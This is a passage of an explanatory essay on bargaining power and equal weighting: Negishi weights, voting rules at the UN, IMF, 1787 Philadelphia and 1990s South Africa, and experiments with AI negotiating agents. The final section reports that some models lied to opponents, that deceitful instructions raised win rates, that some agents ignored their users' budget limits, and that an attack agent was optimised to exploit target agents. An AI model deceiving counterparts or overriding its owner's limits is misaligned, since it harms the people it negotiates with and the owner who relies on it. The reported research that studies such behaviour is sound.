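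Comparing demands with results is a poor way to measure bargaining power here, as in the EU, because negotiators may exaggerate what they want. If developing countries had asked for 600 billion and received the same 300 billion, they would appear to have done better.

### Negishi weights in climate models

Economists also use models to work out which climate policy would be best for the world as a whole. This requires adding up gains and losses in rich and poor regions, so they need weights. Many regional models, including versions of William Nordhaus's RICE, have used *Negishi weights*. These are named after the economist Takashi Negishi, who showed in 1960 that a competitive market outcome maximises a particular weighted sum of people's utilities. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to the utility they would get from one more dollar. An extra dollar therefore counts the same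 whoever receives it, which means that rich people's welfare counts for more.

Suppose the North has 1 billion people who each consume $40,000 a year, and the South has 4 billion who each consume $4,000. Utility is commonly assumed to be the logarithm of consumption, so that a 1 percent rise is worth the same to everyone. An extra dollar then adds 1/40,000 to a northerner's utility and 1/4,000 to a southerner's, which is ten times as much. To make an extra dollar count equally in both regions, the model gives each northerner ten times the weight of a southerner.

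Consider a policy that costs each northerner 100 dollars and saves each southerner 20 dollars of climate damage. The total cost is 100 billion dollars and the total benefit is 80 billion. For small changes like these, the change in welfare, with people counted in billions, is approximately

equal weights: 1 × (−100/40,000) + 4 × (20/4,000) = −0.0025 + 0.02 = +0.0175

Negishi weights: 10 × 1 × (−100/40,000) + 4 × (20/4,000) = −0.025 + 0.02 = −0.005.

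The policy is clearly worthwhile if everyone's welfare counts equally, but not with Negishi weights, which turn the calculation into a comparison of dollars. The North has 20 percent of the people and 71 percent of the total weight, so it scores 3.6 on the yardstick, while the South scores 0.36.

Modellers use Negishi weights for a practical reason. With equal weights and unrestricted transfers, the best policy in the example would redistribute income until everyone consumed 11,200 dollars' worth, cutting northerners' consumption by 72 percent. Climate policy would be a minor detail, and no northern government would agree to the plan. Negishi weights make the existing distribution of income the best one by construction, so modellers can concentrate on emissions. Elizabeth Stanton objected in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (2011) that this hides a large ethical assumption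 in what looks like a technical step. A modeller could instead keep equal weights and forbid large transfers.

The weights also don't predict what governments would sign. If the same policy saved each southerner 30 dollars, the South would gain 120 billion dollars and the policy would pass the Negishi test. The North would still lose 100 billion and would refuse unless the South paid it at least that much. So a model with Negishi weights can recommend a policy that the richer side would veto, even though the model counts that side's people far more heavily.

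The choice between dollars and welfare also matters for trade. In the model of the Uruguay Round, the five economies that negotiated gained ten times as much money per person as everyone else. With logarithmic utility and equal weights for everyone, we would compare percentage gains instead. The estimated gain was 0.15 percent in the rest of Asia, where about half the world's people lived, and 0.01 percent in the United States. By that measure, the five negotiating economies received about 7 percent of the world's welfare gain, a score of about 0.4, while everyone else scored 1.1. These scores assume that the average consumer in the rest of Asia received the estimated gain, because the model has only one representative consumer for the whole region.

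## Voting rights fixed by founding agreements

The founders of an organisation or a state must agree on how its members will settle future disputes. The voting rules they choose can last for centuries, and anyone can compare the votes with the population. The agreements that created the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the US Congress and South Africa's democracy all contain some form of equal vote, but only South Africa's gave every adult citizen an equal vote.

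### The United Nations, 1945

Delegates from 50 countries met in San Francisco between April and June 1945 to write the charter of the United Nations. The leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had already agreed on the most important voting rule at Yalta in February. It let each of the five permanent members of the Security Council (those three plus China and France) block any decision that wasn't procedural. Every state would have one vote in the General Assembly.

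The strongest powers had a good fallback because their armies would dominate the post-war world with or without a charter. The smaller states risked having no organisation, or one that a great power refused to join, as the United States had refused to join the League of Nations. According to the University of San Francisco's *The 1945 San Francisco UNCIO Conference*, the smaller states tried to restrict the veto, strengthen the Assembly and let it interpret the charter, but mostly failed.

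They fought hardest over whether a permanent member could veto attempts to settle a dispute peacefully. New Zealand asked the sponsoring governments which decisions the veto covered. Forde and Evatt reported in a cable to Australia's acting prime minister (*Forde and Evatt to Chifley*, 1945) that only Britain accepted the invitation to explain. Time magazine wrote that the great powers were willing to discuss how to interpret the Yalta agreement but treated the agreement itself as fixed.

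*Voting Procedure*, a May 1945 newspaper report digitised by Papers Past, claimed that the small nations had enough votes to defeat the veto on peaceful settlement. Australia's foreign minister, Herbert Evatt, was more cautious. In *Evatt to Chifley* (Evatt, 1945), sent on 11 June, he told his government that many nations opposed this use of the veto but that changing the voting formula would take a two-thirds majority. Just over a day later, he cabled that Australia's amendment had lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions and 5 delegations absent.

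Evatt took the result as a sign of general sympathy, because Belgium, Canada and India had abstained after declaring support for Australia's position. But the amendment would have fallen short of two thirds even if all 15 abstainers had voted for it (25 votes out of 45, or 56 percent) and the five absentees had joined them (60 percent).

Some of the 20 opponents may also have disliked the veto but feared losing the charter. Tom Connally, a senator in the US delegation, told the small states that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have to report that they had torn up the charter. He then tore up a copy in front of them. A parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand records that, in a General Assembly debate in late 1946, several Latin American governments still resented the suggestion that they had abstained under pressure. They may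 well have been right, because a government with a poor fallback can decide to give way without anyone threatening it.

The details of the UN's voting rules could have turned out differently. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024) points out that negotiators debated whether there should be a veto at all, what it should cover and which states should have it. They also made an exception to one vote per state by giving Stalin extra seats for Ukraine and Byelorussia. He had wanted a seat for every Soviet republic.

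The Assembly now has 193 members. India has about 18 percent of the world's people and 0.5 percent of the votes, so it scores 0.03 on the yardstick. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, scores more than 4,000. The great powers could accept this lopsided voting because most Assembly resolutions are only recommendations. They insisted on vetoes in the Security Council, which can order sanctions and authorise war.

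A vote in the Council is valuable even without a veto. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that American aid to a country rises by an average of 59 percent while it holds one of the Council's temporary seats. Any permanent member can also block the removal of its veto, because amendments to the charter take effect only if all five permanent members ratify them.

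### The International Monetary Fund

The IMF lends to countries that are running out of foreign currency. Forty-four delegations agreed on its rules at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944. The United States held most of the world's monetary gold, and the other countries needed dollars to rebuild, so the Americans could much more easily leave without a deal. The American, British and Canadian delegations had settled on an outline beforehand and largely imposed it on the rest.

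Harry Dexter White, the US Treasury official who drafted the American plan, thought the creditor countries should control the money. But according to the IMF's *The Messy Legacy of Harry Dexter White* (2024), he also insisted that the many small and mostly poor members have at least 10 percent of the votes.

The negotiators met both aims by giving each member 250 *basic votes* plus one vote for every $100,000 of its *quota*, the sum it had to contribute. Quotas totaled $8.8 billion, which produced 88,000 votes, and 44 members would have 11,000 basic votes between them. The basic votes, which were distributed equally, therefore made up 11 percent of the total.

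The quotas supposedly reflected each country's economy. In April 1943, White asked a Treasury economist for a formula based on national income, trade, and gold and dollar holdings. He also told him that the formula should give the United States about $2.9 billion, Britain half as much, the Soviet Union slightly less than Britain, and China somewhat less again. The economist tried dozens of combinations over four days and took some liberties with the income estimates, but he couldn't find a formula that put France below China.

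| Country | Formula, $ million | Agreed in 1944, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,900 | 2,750 |
| Britain | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Soviet Union | 763 | 1,200 |
| China | 350 | 550 |
| France | 700–800 | 450 |

White began by ranking his country's wartime allies, then had someone look for a formula that fitted the ranking. Where the formula didn't fit, the negotiators changed the numbers. The weighting was therefore ad hoc, though it looks proportional to contribution to anyone who doesn't know how the formula came about.

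The share of votes divided equally fell from White's 10 percent to about 2 percent by the early 2000s, because quotas grew much faster than the number of members while each member's basic votes stayed at 250. A reform agreed in 2008 replaced the fixed number with a fixed percentage. Under the amended text, which the Parliament of Australia published, members share 5.502 percent of all votes equally, so further increases in quotas can't reduce that percentage.

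The formula has changed as well. Tran (2024), in *Understanding the debate over IMF quota reform*, gives the current weights:

calculated quota = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95,

where each item is the country's share of the world total. Openness measures its payments to and from other countries, and variability measures how much its receipts fluctuate. (Tran prints the 0.95 as a multiplier, but multiplying every country's result by the same number wouldn't change its share.) The exponent slightly favours small economies, like the one in the formula for dividing ministries. A country whose economic score is 100 times another's gets a calculated quota about 79 times as large.

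Population doesn't appear in the formula. The table uses official vote counts from the IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017) and approximate populations for the same year. Vote shares have hardly changed since.

| Member | Votes | People, millions | Votes per million people | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 831,407 | 325 | 2,560 | 3.9 |
| China | 306,294 | 1,400 | 219 | 0.33 |
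| Luxembourg | 14,682 | 0.6 | 24,500 | 37 |

An American therefore has about 12 times the voting weight of a Chinese citizen, and a Luxembourger has about 112 times. *A Challenging Imperative* (Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, 2025) reports that advanced economies have about 15 percent of the world's people and 60 percent of the votes. Their share of the votes is about 4 times their share of the population, while the ratio for everyone else is about 0.5. The countries most likely to need a loan have little say in setting its conditions, which their people have to live with.

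Developing countries would also have more votes if votes strictly followed economic size. According to Colodenco and colleagues, emerging and developing economies produce about 60 percent of world output, adjusted for price differences between countries, but have about 40 percent of the votes.

Applying the existing formula strictly would raise China's vote share from 6.1 to 13.8 percent, but it would cut sub-Saharan Africa's from 4.6 to 3.9 percent and the American share from 16.5 to 14 percent. The United States would then lose its veto, because the Articles printed by Justice Canada require 85 percent of the votes to change quotas. The original Articles, in the U.S. Statutes at Large, required only 80 percent, and under that rule a 16.5 percent share could not block a change. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) says the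 United States chose to let its share fall as new members joined, while protecting its veto.

Raising basic votes could narrow the gap without arguing over economic statistics. Colodenco and colleagues calculate that raising them to 14.3 percent of the total would give sub-Saharan Africa 6.4 percent of the votes. The United States would have 15.01 percent, just enough to keep its veto, but China's share would fall to 5.6 percent. Weighting states more equally would therefore leave people in China, already one of the least represented countries, even further behind.

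The latest completed review of quotas, the sixteenth, ended in December 2023. Members agreed to raise every quota by 50 percent, which would leave their shares unchanged. Even this increase has not taken effect, because too few members have formally consented. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) moved the deadline for consent to 15 November 2026. In October 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said his government was still seeking congressional approval, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*. He also wanted any future change in shares to follow a new formula.

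The seventeenth review is due to end in 2028, according to Boston University's *The IMF’s 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*. In April, the IMF (2026) published principles for the review. They call for shares that better reflect members' positions in the world economy, but they also rule out "excessive change" in any member's share in a single review and protect the shares of the poorest members.

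China has meanwhile improved its fallback by leading the creation in 2016 of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4 percent of the votes. According to the Congressional Research Service, many people see frustration with its share of votes at the older institutions as one of China's motives.

### The United States, 1787

Twelve of the thirteen American states sent delegates to Philadelphia in 1787 to strengthen their union. Virginia's delegates proposed a congress with two houses, both representing states in proportion to their population or wealth. New Jersey's delegates proposed keeping a single house with one vote per state.

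The small states had a good fallback because they had equal votes under the existing constitution, the Articles of Confederation. Nobody could amend the Articles without the consent of all thirteen states. Delaware had told its delegates not to give up its equal vote. The Convention also voted by state, so Delaware's vote counted as much as that of Virginia, which had about thirteen times as many people.

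On 16 July the delegates agreed on equal votes for states in the Senate and seats by population in the House of Representatives. Five states voted for this compromise and four against, with Massachusetts divided. In the 1790 census, the five states had about 1.2 million people and the four had 1.5 million. If the Convention had weighted votes by population instead of giving each state one vote, the compromise would probably have failed.

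The small states then made their gain almost permanent through Article V, under which no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. In the 2020 census, California had 39.5 million people and Wyoming 0.58 million, so a Wyoming resident has 68 times as much weight in the Senate as a Californian.

However, their fallback became worse after the Convention. The new constitution would take effect among the ratifying states once nine had ratified it, despite the old requirement of unanimity. Rhode Island, which had stayed away from Philadelphia, held out until 1790, when it joined after the US Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with it. Like developing countries at the end of the Uruguay Round, it could no longer choose its previous arrangement.

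Allocating seats by population also raised the question of whether to count enslaved people. Delegates from South Carolina wanted to count them fully, although no enslaved person would be able to vote. Some northerners objected to counting them at all, since the southern states treated them as property. The two sides agreed to count all free inhabitants and three fifths of enslaved people, a fraction that Congress had proposed in 1783 for dividing taxes among the states. This count would determine both House seats and each state's share of direct taxes. Congress rarely levied such taxes, so the southern states gained seats and gave up little in return.

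The effect was large, as the apportionment after the 1790 census shows. Congress allowed one seat for every 33,000 people counted and ignored fractions.

| How enslaved people count | Virginia's population for seats | Virginia's seats |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 454,983 | 13 |
| Three fifths | 630,559 | 19 |
| Fully | 747,610 | 22 |

Massachusetts, which then included Maine, had 475,000 inhabitants, all of them free. It had 20,000 more free people than Virginia but only 14 seats to Virginia's 19.

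The three-fifths clause gave enslaved people no influence and gave the added representation to the people who claimed to own them, though it is often described as treating an enslaved person as three fifths of a human being. Counting enslaved people fully would have looked more equal but given slavery's defenders even more power. Enslaved people had no one at the Convention who could bargain on their behalf, and several delegates who disliked slavery gave way because they thought Georgia and South Carolina would otherwise stay out of the union.

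### South Africa, 1990–94

South Africa is the best counterexample to the sceptic's claim, because its talks began between very unequal sides and ended in one person, one vote. White people were about 13 percent of the population, but their chamber dominated the parliament of 1984. Coloured (mixed-race) and Indian voters had separate chambers, and the Black majority had none. In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk lifted the ban on the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, and soon released Nelson Mandela from prison.

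Nineteen parties and governments began formal talks in December 1991, but the ANC and de Klerk's National Party mattered most. The government controlled an undefeated army, the police and the civil service. The ANC had most of the population's support and could call strikes that shut down much of the economy, but it couldn't overthrow the state by force.

Both sides' fallbacks were getting worse. Foreign banks had stopped renewing the country's loans in 1985, and sanctions and unrest discouraged investment. The end of the Cold War deprived the ANC of Soviet support, though it also made the ANC less frightening to white voters. In *Forging Democracy from Below* (2000), the political scientist Elisabeth Wood argues that years of strikes and protests cut the returns on white-owned businesses until their owners preferred a compromise. On this account, the strikes and protests gave bargaining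 power to people who had no vote.

The National Party had wanted to share power permanently. Its 1991 proposals included a presidency that would rotate among the leaders of the largest parties and an upper house in which smaller parties could block laws. The ANC wanted majority rule under a constitution written by an elected assembly. Talks broke down in 1992, partly over how large a majority the assembly would need to adopt the constitution. Political violence killed thousands of people during the negotiations.

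Joe Slovo, the leader of the ANC's communist allies, then proposed offering the white minority "sunset clauses", or guarantees that would expire. The deal that negotiators reached in November 1993 included them.

| Concern of the white minority | What it obtained |
|---|---|
| A share in government | For up to five years, cabinet posts in proportion to seats for any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats, and a deputy president for any party with at least 80 |
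| Jobs | Continued employment and pensions for existing civil servants |
| Property | A constitutional right to property, with compensation if the state took it |
| Prosecution | Amnesty for politically motivated crimes |
| The final constitution | 34 principles agreed in advance, which a new Constitutional Court would enforce |
| Local government | Half the ward seats in the first local elections for areas outside the Black townships, whatever their population |

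The last of these departed directly from equal votes. In national elections, however, every adult citizen had the same vote, and parties won seats in proportion to their support. In April 1994 the ANC won 252 seats, the National Party 82 and the Inkatha Freedom Party 43. The National Party was only two seats above the threshold for a deputy president, and de Klerk took that post. Because the constitution required the parties to follow Gamson's Law, they got 18, 6 and 3 of the 27 ministries, almost exactly their shares of the coalition's seats.

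The white parties had a share in government but no veto. The cabinet was supposed to seek consensus, but the ANC could outvote its partners. The National Party left in 1996, after the new constitution did not provide for power-sharing beyond 1999.

The property clause had a longer effect. Apartheid laws had reserved the great majority of the land for white people, and the new government promised to redistribute 30 percent of white-owned farmland within five years. It fell far short, though lack of money and poor administration were probably as much to blame as the constitution. In 2017, a government land audit found that white people still owned 72 percent of the farmland owned by individuals. White South Africans were by then about 8 percent of the population, so this land scores about 9 for them on the yardstick, compared with 1 for everyone on the vote.

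The settlement shows that unequal parties can negotiate a rule that weights everyone in a population equally. It is weaker evidence that equality wins on principle, because per-person equality was the rule that best served the ANC, which most voters supported. The minority accepted it in return for limits on what the majority could do with its votes. People outside the country, including those in neighbouring states that depended on its economy, had no vote.

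### Why elites extend the vote

South Africa's white minority voted to share its power, and so did parliaments elected by property owners in nineteenth-century Europe, which repeatedly gave the vote to people without property. Economists have two main theories of why these parliaments did so.

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites extended the vote to prevent revolution. Elites could offer people money instead, but a promise to keep paying isn't credible, because the threat of revolution may soon pass. Voting rights are harder to take back, so they let people secure future payments themselves.

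Suppose the poor could seize 8 units a year by revolting, and everyone looks 20 years ahead. A revolution would be worth 160 units to them. The poor can organise a revolt this year but will be able to in only one of every five later years. The elite can pay at most 10 units a year, and it will pay only when the poor could revolt. The poor can then expect

10 + 19 × ⅕ × 10 = 48 units,

so they revolt. If they had the vote, they could tax the elite by 9 units every year, for a total of 180, and they would have no reason to revolt. The elite gives them the vote because the alternative is to lose everything.

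A constant threat of revolution can make democracy less likely. If the poor could revolt every year, the elite would have to pay them every year, so the poor could trust the payments to continue. A little over 8 units a year would prevent revolution and cost the elite less than giving the poor the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had Europe's strongest socialist movement, developed a welfare state before full democracy.

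The best evidence for the theory comes from Britain's Reform Act of 1832. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places close to the Swing riots, a wave of unrest among farm workers in 1830 and 1831, were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831. This suggests that fear of unrest changed votes at a decisive moment. However, the Act gave the vote mainly to middle-class men, and the reformed parliament made poor relief harsher in 1834, which is hard to explain if the aim was to appease the poor.

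*Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico, 2004) shows how an elite could benefit from letting more people vote, even without a threat. When few people can vote, politicians can win by promising favours to a narrow majority. As the number of voters grows, each one's share of the favours shrinks, and politicians do better by promising things that benefit everyone, such as clean water.

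Suppose a town has 400 voters and a budget of 1,000 units. The council can spend the money on a sewer worth 3 units to every resident, or on favours for 201 voters, who would get about 5 units each. Those 201 prefer the favours, so a majority votes against the sewer. But a voter who doesn't know whether they will be in the favoured half can expect only about 2.5 units from favours, and would rather have the sewer. If the town lets 2,000 people vote, favours for a majority are worth only about 1 unit each, so the majority votes for the sewer. The original voters are then better off on average too.

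Lizzeri and Persico point out that British towns spent much more on public health and roads as the electorate grew in the nineteenth century. But towns also had other reasons to build sewers, because their populations were growing and people were learning how disease spread. In *The Retrenchment Hypothesis and the Extension of the Franchise in England and Wales* (2010), Aidt, Martin Daunton and Jayasri Dutta found that extending the local vote to poorer taxpayers at first slowed this spending, because these new voters didn't want to pay for it.

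South Africa fits the first theory better, and Acemoglu and Robinson use it as a main example in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). But its negotiators also faced the same problem in reverse, because the white minority would have little means of holding the majority to its promises after giving up control of the army. They therefore put the guarantees in a constitution that took more than a simple majority to change, and gave a court the power to enforce them.

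In both theories, excluded people gain the vote because extending it benefits existing voters. Under either theory, those voters have no reason to include a group that can't revolt and whose votes wouldn't improve public spending. Enslaved Americans were in roughly that position in 1787, at least as the delegates saw it.

### Whether equal votes bring equal influence

Citizens with equal votes may still have unequal influence on what their government does. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested this in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), using 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in US policy. For each proposed change, they estimated support among people with average incomes and among people richer than 90 percent of Americans. They also recorded the positions of major interest groups and whether the government adopted the change within four years.

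Policy seemed to be linked to average citizens' views when those views were considered alone, but the link almost vanished when the analysis included the views of the affluent and interest groups. The government adopted about 30 percent of proposals whether few or most average citizens supported them. It adopted about 18 percent of proposals that 20 percent of the affluent supported, and about 45 percent of those that 80 percent of the affluent supported.

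Newspapers reported this as proof that the United States was an oligarchy. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans mostly want the same things. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in the same data that majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals. On the remaining 185, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent. A difference of this size would not be surprising if the government had decided these cases by tossing a coin.

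Omar Bashir used simulated data in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) to show that Gilens and Page's method could greatly underestimate the influence of average citizens. When two groups have very similar views and surveys measure both imprecisely, a statistical model can attribute one group's influence to the other.

Peter Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that average citizens usually get what they want even if only the rich have influence. In his reply the same year, Gilens objected that this is representation by coincidence, which would end as soon as average citizens and the rich disagreed. Country B was in the same position when it happened to agree with country A, which dominated the grid's council. Enns is right that average Americans often get the policies they want, but this doesn't show that their wishes affect the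 result.

For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with its supporters. Some requests, chosen at random, mentioned that the people attending had donated to campaigns. Those groups met senior officials three to four times as often as the others. The experiment measured access, not legislation, but people with equal votes were clearly treated unequally.

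Donations can't be the whole explanation, because similar patterns appear where they matter less. In Germany, parties get much of their money from the state, yet *Not Just Money* (2021), by Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer, found that policy there also followed the preferences of better-off citizens more closely than those of worse-off ones. Poorer citizens are less likely to vote, and few members of parliament have ever had a working-class job, so politicians may hear less about what poorer people want.

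The gap may be fairly small in most countries. In *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (2024), Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell compared opinion surveys with policy across many countries and found that policy matched the views of the rich only slightly more often than those of the poor. Like the scores for governments in the European Union, this comparison measures success rather than influence. Surveys also ask only about proposals that have reached the political agenda, so an idea that would benefit poor people but that no party has taken up can't count as a defeat for them.

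## Experiments with AI negotiators

Some companies already let AI agents negotiate contracts and prices. These agents are usually large language models, such as GPT or Claude, that have been told what their owner wants. An agent doesn't change what its owner would get without a deal, so it can't remove differences in fallbacks. It could remove differences in skill if everyone used the same agent. Two copies of one program would satisfy Nash's assumption that bargainers are equally skilled, which people rarely do. But if some people have better agents than others, the agents become a new source of unequal power.

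### Two copies of the same model

Even copies of the same model don't reliably split a surplus equally. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had copies of a model play both the seller and the buyer of an item, and varied the surplus from 10 to 90 units. When two copies of Claude 4.5 Sonnet bargained, the seller got more if the surplus was below about 50 units, and the buyer got more if it was larger. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the advantage switched at about 65 units.

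The seller always spoke first, and in a further 100 games the opening price largely determined the final one. The rank correlation between the two, which would be 1 if they put the games in the same order, was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. Opening prices clustered on round numbers, especially 50, whatever the item had cost the seller. Round numbers are easy focal points, but a price of 50 favours the side whose limit is further from it. If the item cost the seller 25 and the buyer would pay up to 65, that price gives the seller 25 units of the surplus and the buyer 15. If the item cost 38 and the buyer would pay up to 78, it gives the seller 12 units and the buyer 28.

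Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared people with two language models in a trading game. Each of three players started with 10 chips of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone. The other colours were worth different amounts to different players, who knew only their own values. Players took turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another. The researchers recruited 216 people, then gave the language models and a specially written program the same starting positions. The program, a Bayesian agent, listed the values the other players might place on their chips, ruled out values that didn't fit the trades those players accepted or refused, and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain.

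In games with three colours of chip, groups of people achieved 59 percent of the largest possible total gain, and groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62 percent. Across all versions of the game, the Bayesian agents achieved 74 to 80 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro only 42 to 45 percent. These percentages don't measure how equally the members of a group shared the gain.

People and GPT-4o did about equally well but traded very differently. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, and others often refused. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes at a loss, and other copies of the same model usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and many of their offers were refused.

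Trading one chip for one chip doesn't mean both players gain equally. If a green chip is worth 50 cents to both players, but a blue chip is worth 45 cents to one and 90 cents to the other, then when the first player trades a blue chip for the second's green one, the first gains 5 cents and the second gains 40. Players could see the number of chips but not what they were worth to others, so they traded one for one. Roth and Malouf's pairs had also used the equality they could see.

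Qian and colleagues suggest that the models make concessions partly because their training rewards cooperative conversation. This did little harm in the experiment because every group contained only one type of player, so each model faced others that conceded as readily. If a model had traded with two Bayesian agents, it would probably have given away much more than it got back. The models date from 2024, and some later ones bargain much harder.

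### Stronger agents against weaker ones

Ríos and colleagues also had different models play each other. In an ultimatum game with several rounds of offers, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept an average of about 83 of the 100 units when it made the first proposal to GPT-4.1 mini, leaving the weaker model 17 at most. GPT-4.1 mini scores close to the full GPT-4.1 on general reasoning tests, so those tests would not have predicted how badly it negotiates.

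Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, looked for a general pattern in more than 5,000 games between more than 30 models. They measured a model's capability mainly by its rating on LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In each game, up to ten agents divided a set of items, negotiated a treaty or decided together which public projects to fund. The researchers varied how much the agents' interests conflicted.

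More capable agents increased the joint gain but also took more from weaker ones. For example, two weak agents might find a deal worth 60 units and take 30 each. If one owner switches to a stronger agent, the deal might be worth 80, with 55 going to that owner and 25 to the other, who is worse off than before. Zhang and colleagues found that play changes from fair to exploitative within the range of today's leading models. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably improve its results. A higher rating also did not always help when interests conflicted sharply, according to a second version of the abstract of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*.

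Researchers need a standard of fairness to call a share exploitative. A Princeton thesis with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), used the Nash solution for items and treaties. For public projects it used *Lindahl cost sharing*, in which each party pays in proportion to its benefit. If a project costs 60 units and is worth 60 to one party and 40 to the other, they should pay 36 and 24. Both standards describe a fair deal between negotiators, regardless of how many people each negotiator represents.

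Zhang and colleagues found that treaty bargaining was more stable than the other two games when agents differed in capability. But the thesis found the strongest signs of exploitation in item allocation and treaty talks, so it is too early to say that treaties protect the weaker side. In preliminary experiments with more than two agents, the thesis also found that the stronger agent's advantage could persist or even grow when agents formed coalitions or settled on focal points.

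Other researchers disagree about how much capability matters. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), on bargaining within supply chains, finds that capability mainly raises the total gain, while how that gain is divided depends more on which company made the model. A model from one company could outbargain a more capable model from another. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four leading models with people and found that better models did not negotiate better. People adapted to the situation, but the models took positions at the extremes of the range of possible deals, regardless of their bargaining strength.

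If agents ignore their owners' leverage, people with poor fallbacks may do better by delegating than by negotiating in person. But the shares would depend on how the particular models tend to bargain, not on any rule of fairness. Four models are also a small sample compared with Zhang and colleagues' 30.

### People against machines

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, against students at the end of a negotiation course at an elite American business school. In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3 percent of the surplus and the students 39.7 percent. The students always played the seller, so their role may explain part of the difference. The figures also leave out talks that ended without a deal.

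The students did better in a seven-issue negotiation over a job, having just had extra coaching for this kind of problem. They took 53.8 percent of the surplus in 40 negotiations, though the difference from GPT-5's share could easily be chance. People who can't afford a business school course may have more to gain from using an agent, but more to lose from facing one without help.

Better software can narrow the gaps between models. Zhu and colleagues added a routine that made a model track the other side's apparent preferences and plan each round. They had two copies of each model negotiate a job offer and scored their combined gains. Pairs of students scored 0.87. With the routine, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 0.80 to 0.90, while GPT-5 improved only from 0.96 to 0.97. The routine also narrowed the gaps when different models competed.

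Some of the other ways to improve an agent come at someone else's expense. In the conquest game of *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), an agent won 22.2 percent of the time. Instructions to demand better deals raised its win rate to 30.9 percent, and a more deceitful strategy raised it to 32.7 percent. Anyone can write such instructions, but one player's extra wins are other players' losses.

In *PieArena*, models that lied more than their opponents also took a larger share, but the effect seems small. Zhu and colleagues estimate that one extra unit of lying is worth 3.2 percentage points of the surplus. If one unit is the difference between never lying and always lying, the gap between Grok 4, with a lie rate of about 11 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro, with about 40 percent, would be worth less than 1 point.

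Most models in *PieArena* avoided deals worse than their fallback at least 99 percent of the time, and the worst model avoided them 95 percent of the time. But they may accept worse deals against an opponent designed to exploit them. *Profit is the Red Team* (2026) optimised attacking agents to earn as much as possible from a fixed target agent. In several games, including ultimatum bargaining and trade between two parties, the targets often ended up with less than they could have guaranteed themselves by refusing. The owner of such an agent effectively has a negative bargaining weight and would do better not to negotiate.

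### Agents that bargain for people

When people write their own agents' instructions, some of the differences between those people carry over to the agents. Qian and colleagues describe an experimental market, run by Imas and others, in which agents negotiated from instructions that people had written. The results varied more than when people negotiated directly.

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a much larger competition. Entrants wrote and refined instructions for agents, which then conducted more than 180,000 negotiations with one another. According to MIT Sloan, the entrants came from over 40 countries. The researchers found that principles from human negotiation still mattered, and were surprised by the role of warmth. Someone who understands negotiation may therefore get more out of an agent.

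In Rubinstein's model, people who need a deal soon get the smaller share. Delegation could help them, because the split would be equal if they could send an agent that bargained as patiently as the other side. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* points out that owners can choose how patiently their agents act, but delay still harms the owners as much as before. An owner who needs the money soon therefore takes a bigger risk by choosing a patient agent, particularly if the other side does the same.

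An agent may also fail to do what its owner wants. Ríos and colleagues cite experiments on consumer markets in which people with weaker agents got worse deals. Some agents ignored users' budget limits, and others failed to reach deals that would have benefited both sides.

### Agents with different fairness rules

Agents may also fail to agree because each has learned a different idea of a fair deal. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) identified this problem before language models became common negotiators. They considered agents whose owners train them separately and haven't agreed on a rule for dividing the gains.

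Suppose two companies' agents must each choose plan B or plan S. The table gives the gains of the first company, then the second.

| | Second agent chooses B | Second agent chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| First agent chooses B | 40, 10 | 0, 0 |
| First agent chooses S | 0, 0 | 20, 20 |

The utilitarian solution is plan B, because its total is 50 rather than 40. The egalitarian solution is plan S, because the worse-off company gets 20 rather than 10. The Nash solution is for both agents to follow the result of a coin toss they can both see. The companies then get 30 and 15 on average, and the product of those gains is 450, compared with 400 for either plan alone. If one agent has learned the utilitarian rule and the other the egalitarian one, the agents will choose different plans and both companies will get nothing.

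The agents can fail to agree even when neither is selfish. Suppose the first company's agent is egalitarian and the second's is utilitarian. Each then insists on the plan that is worse for its own company.

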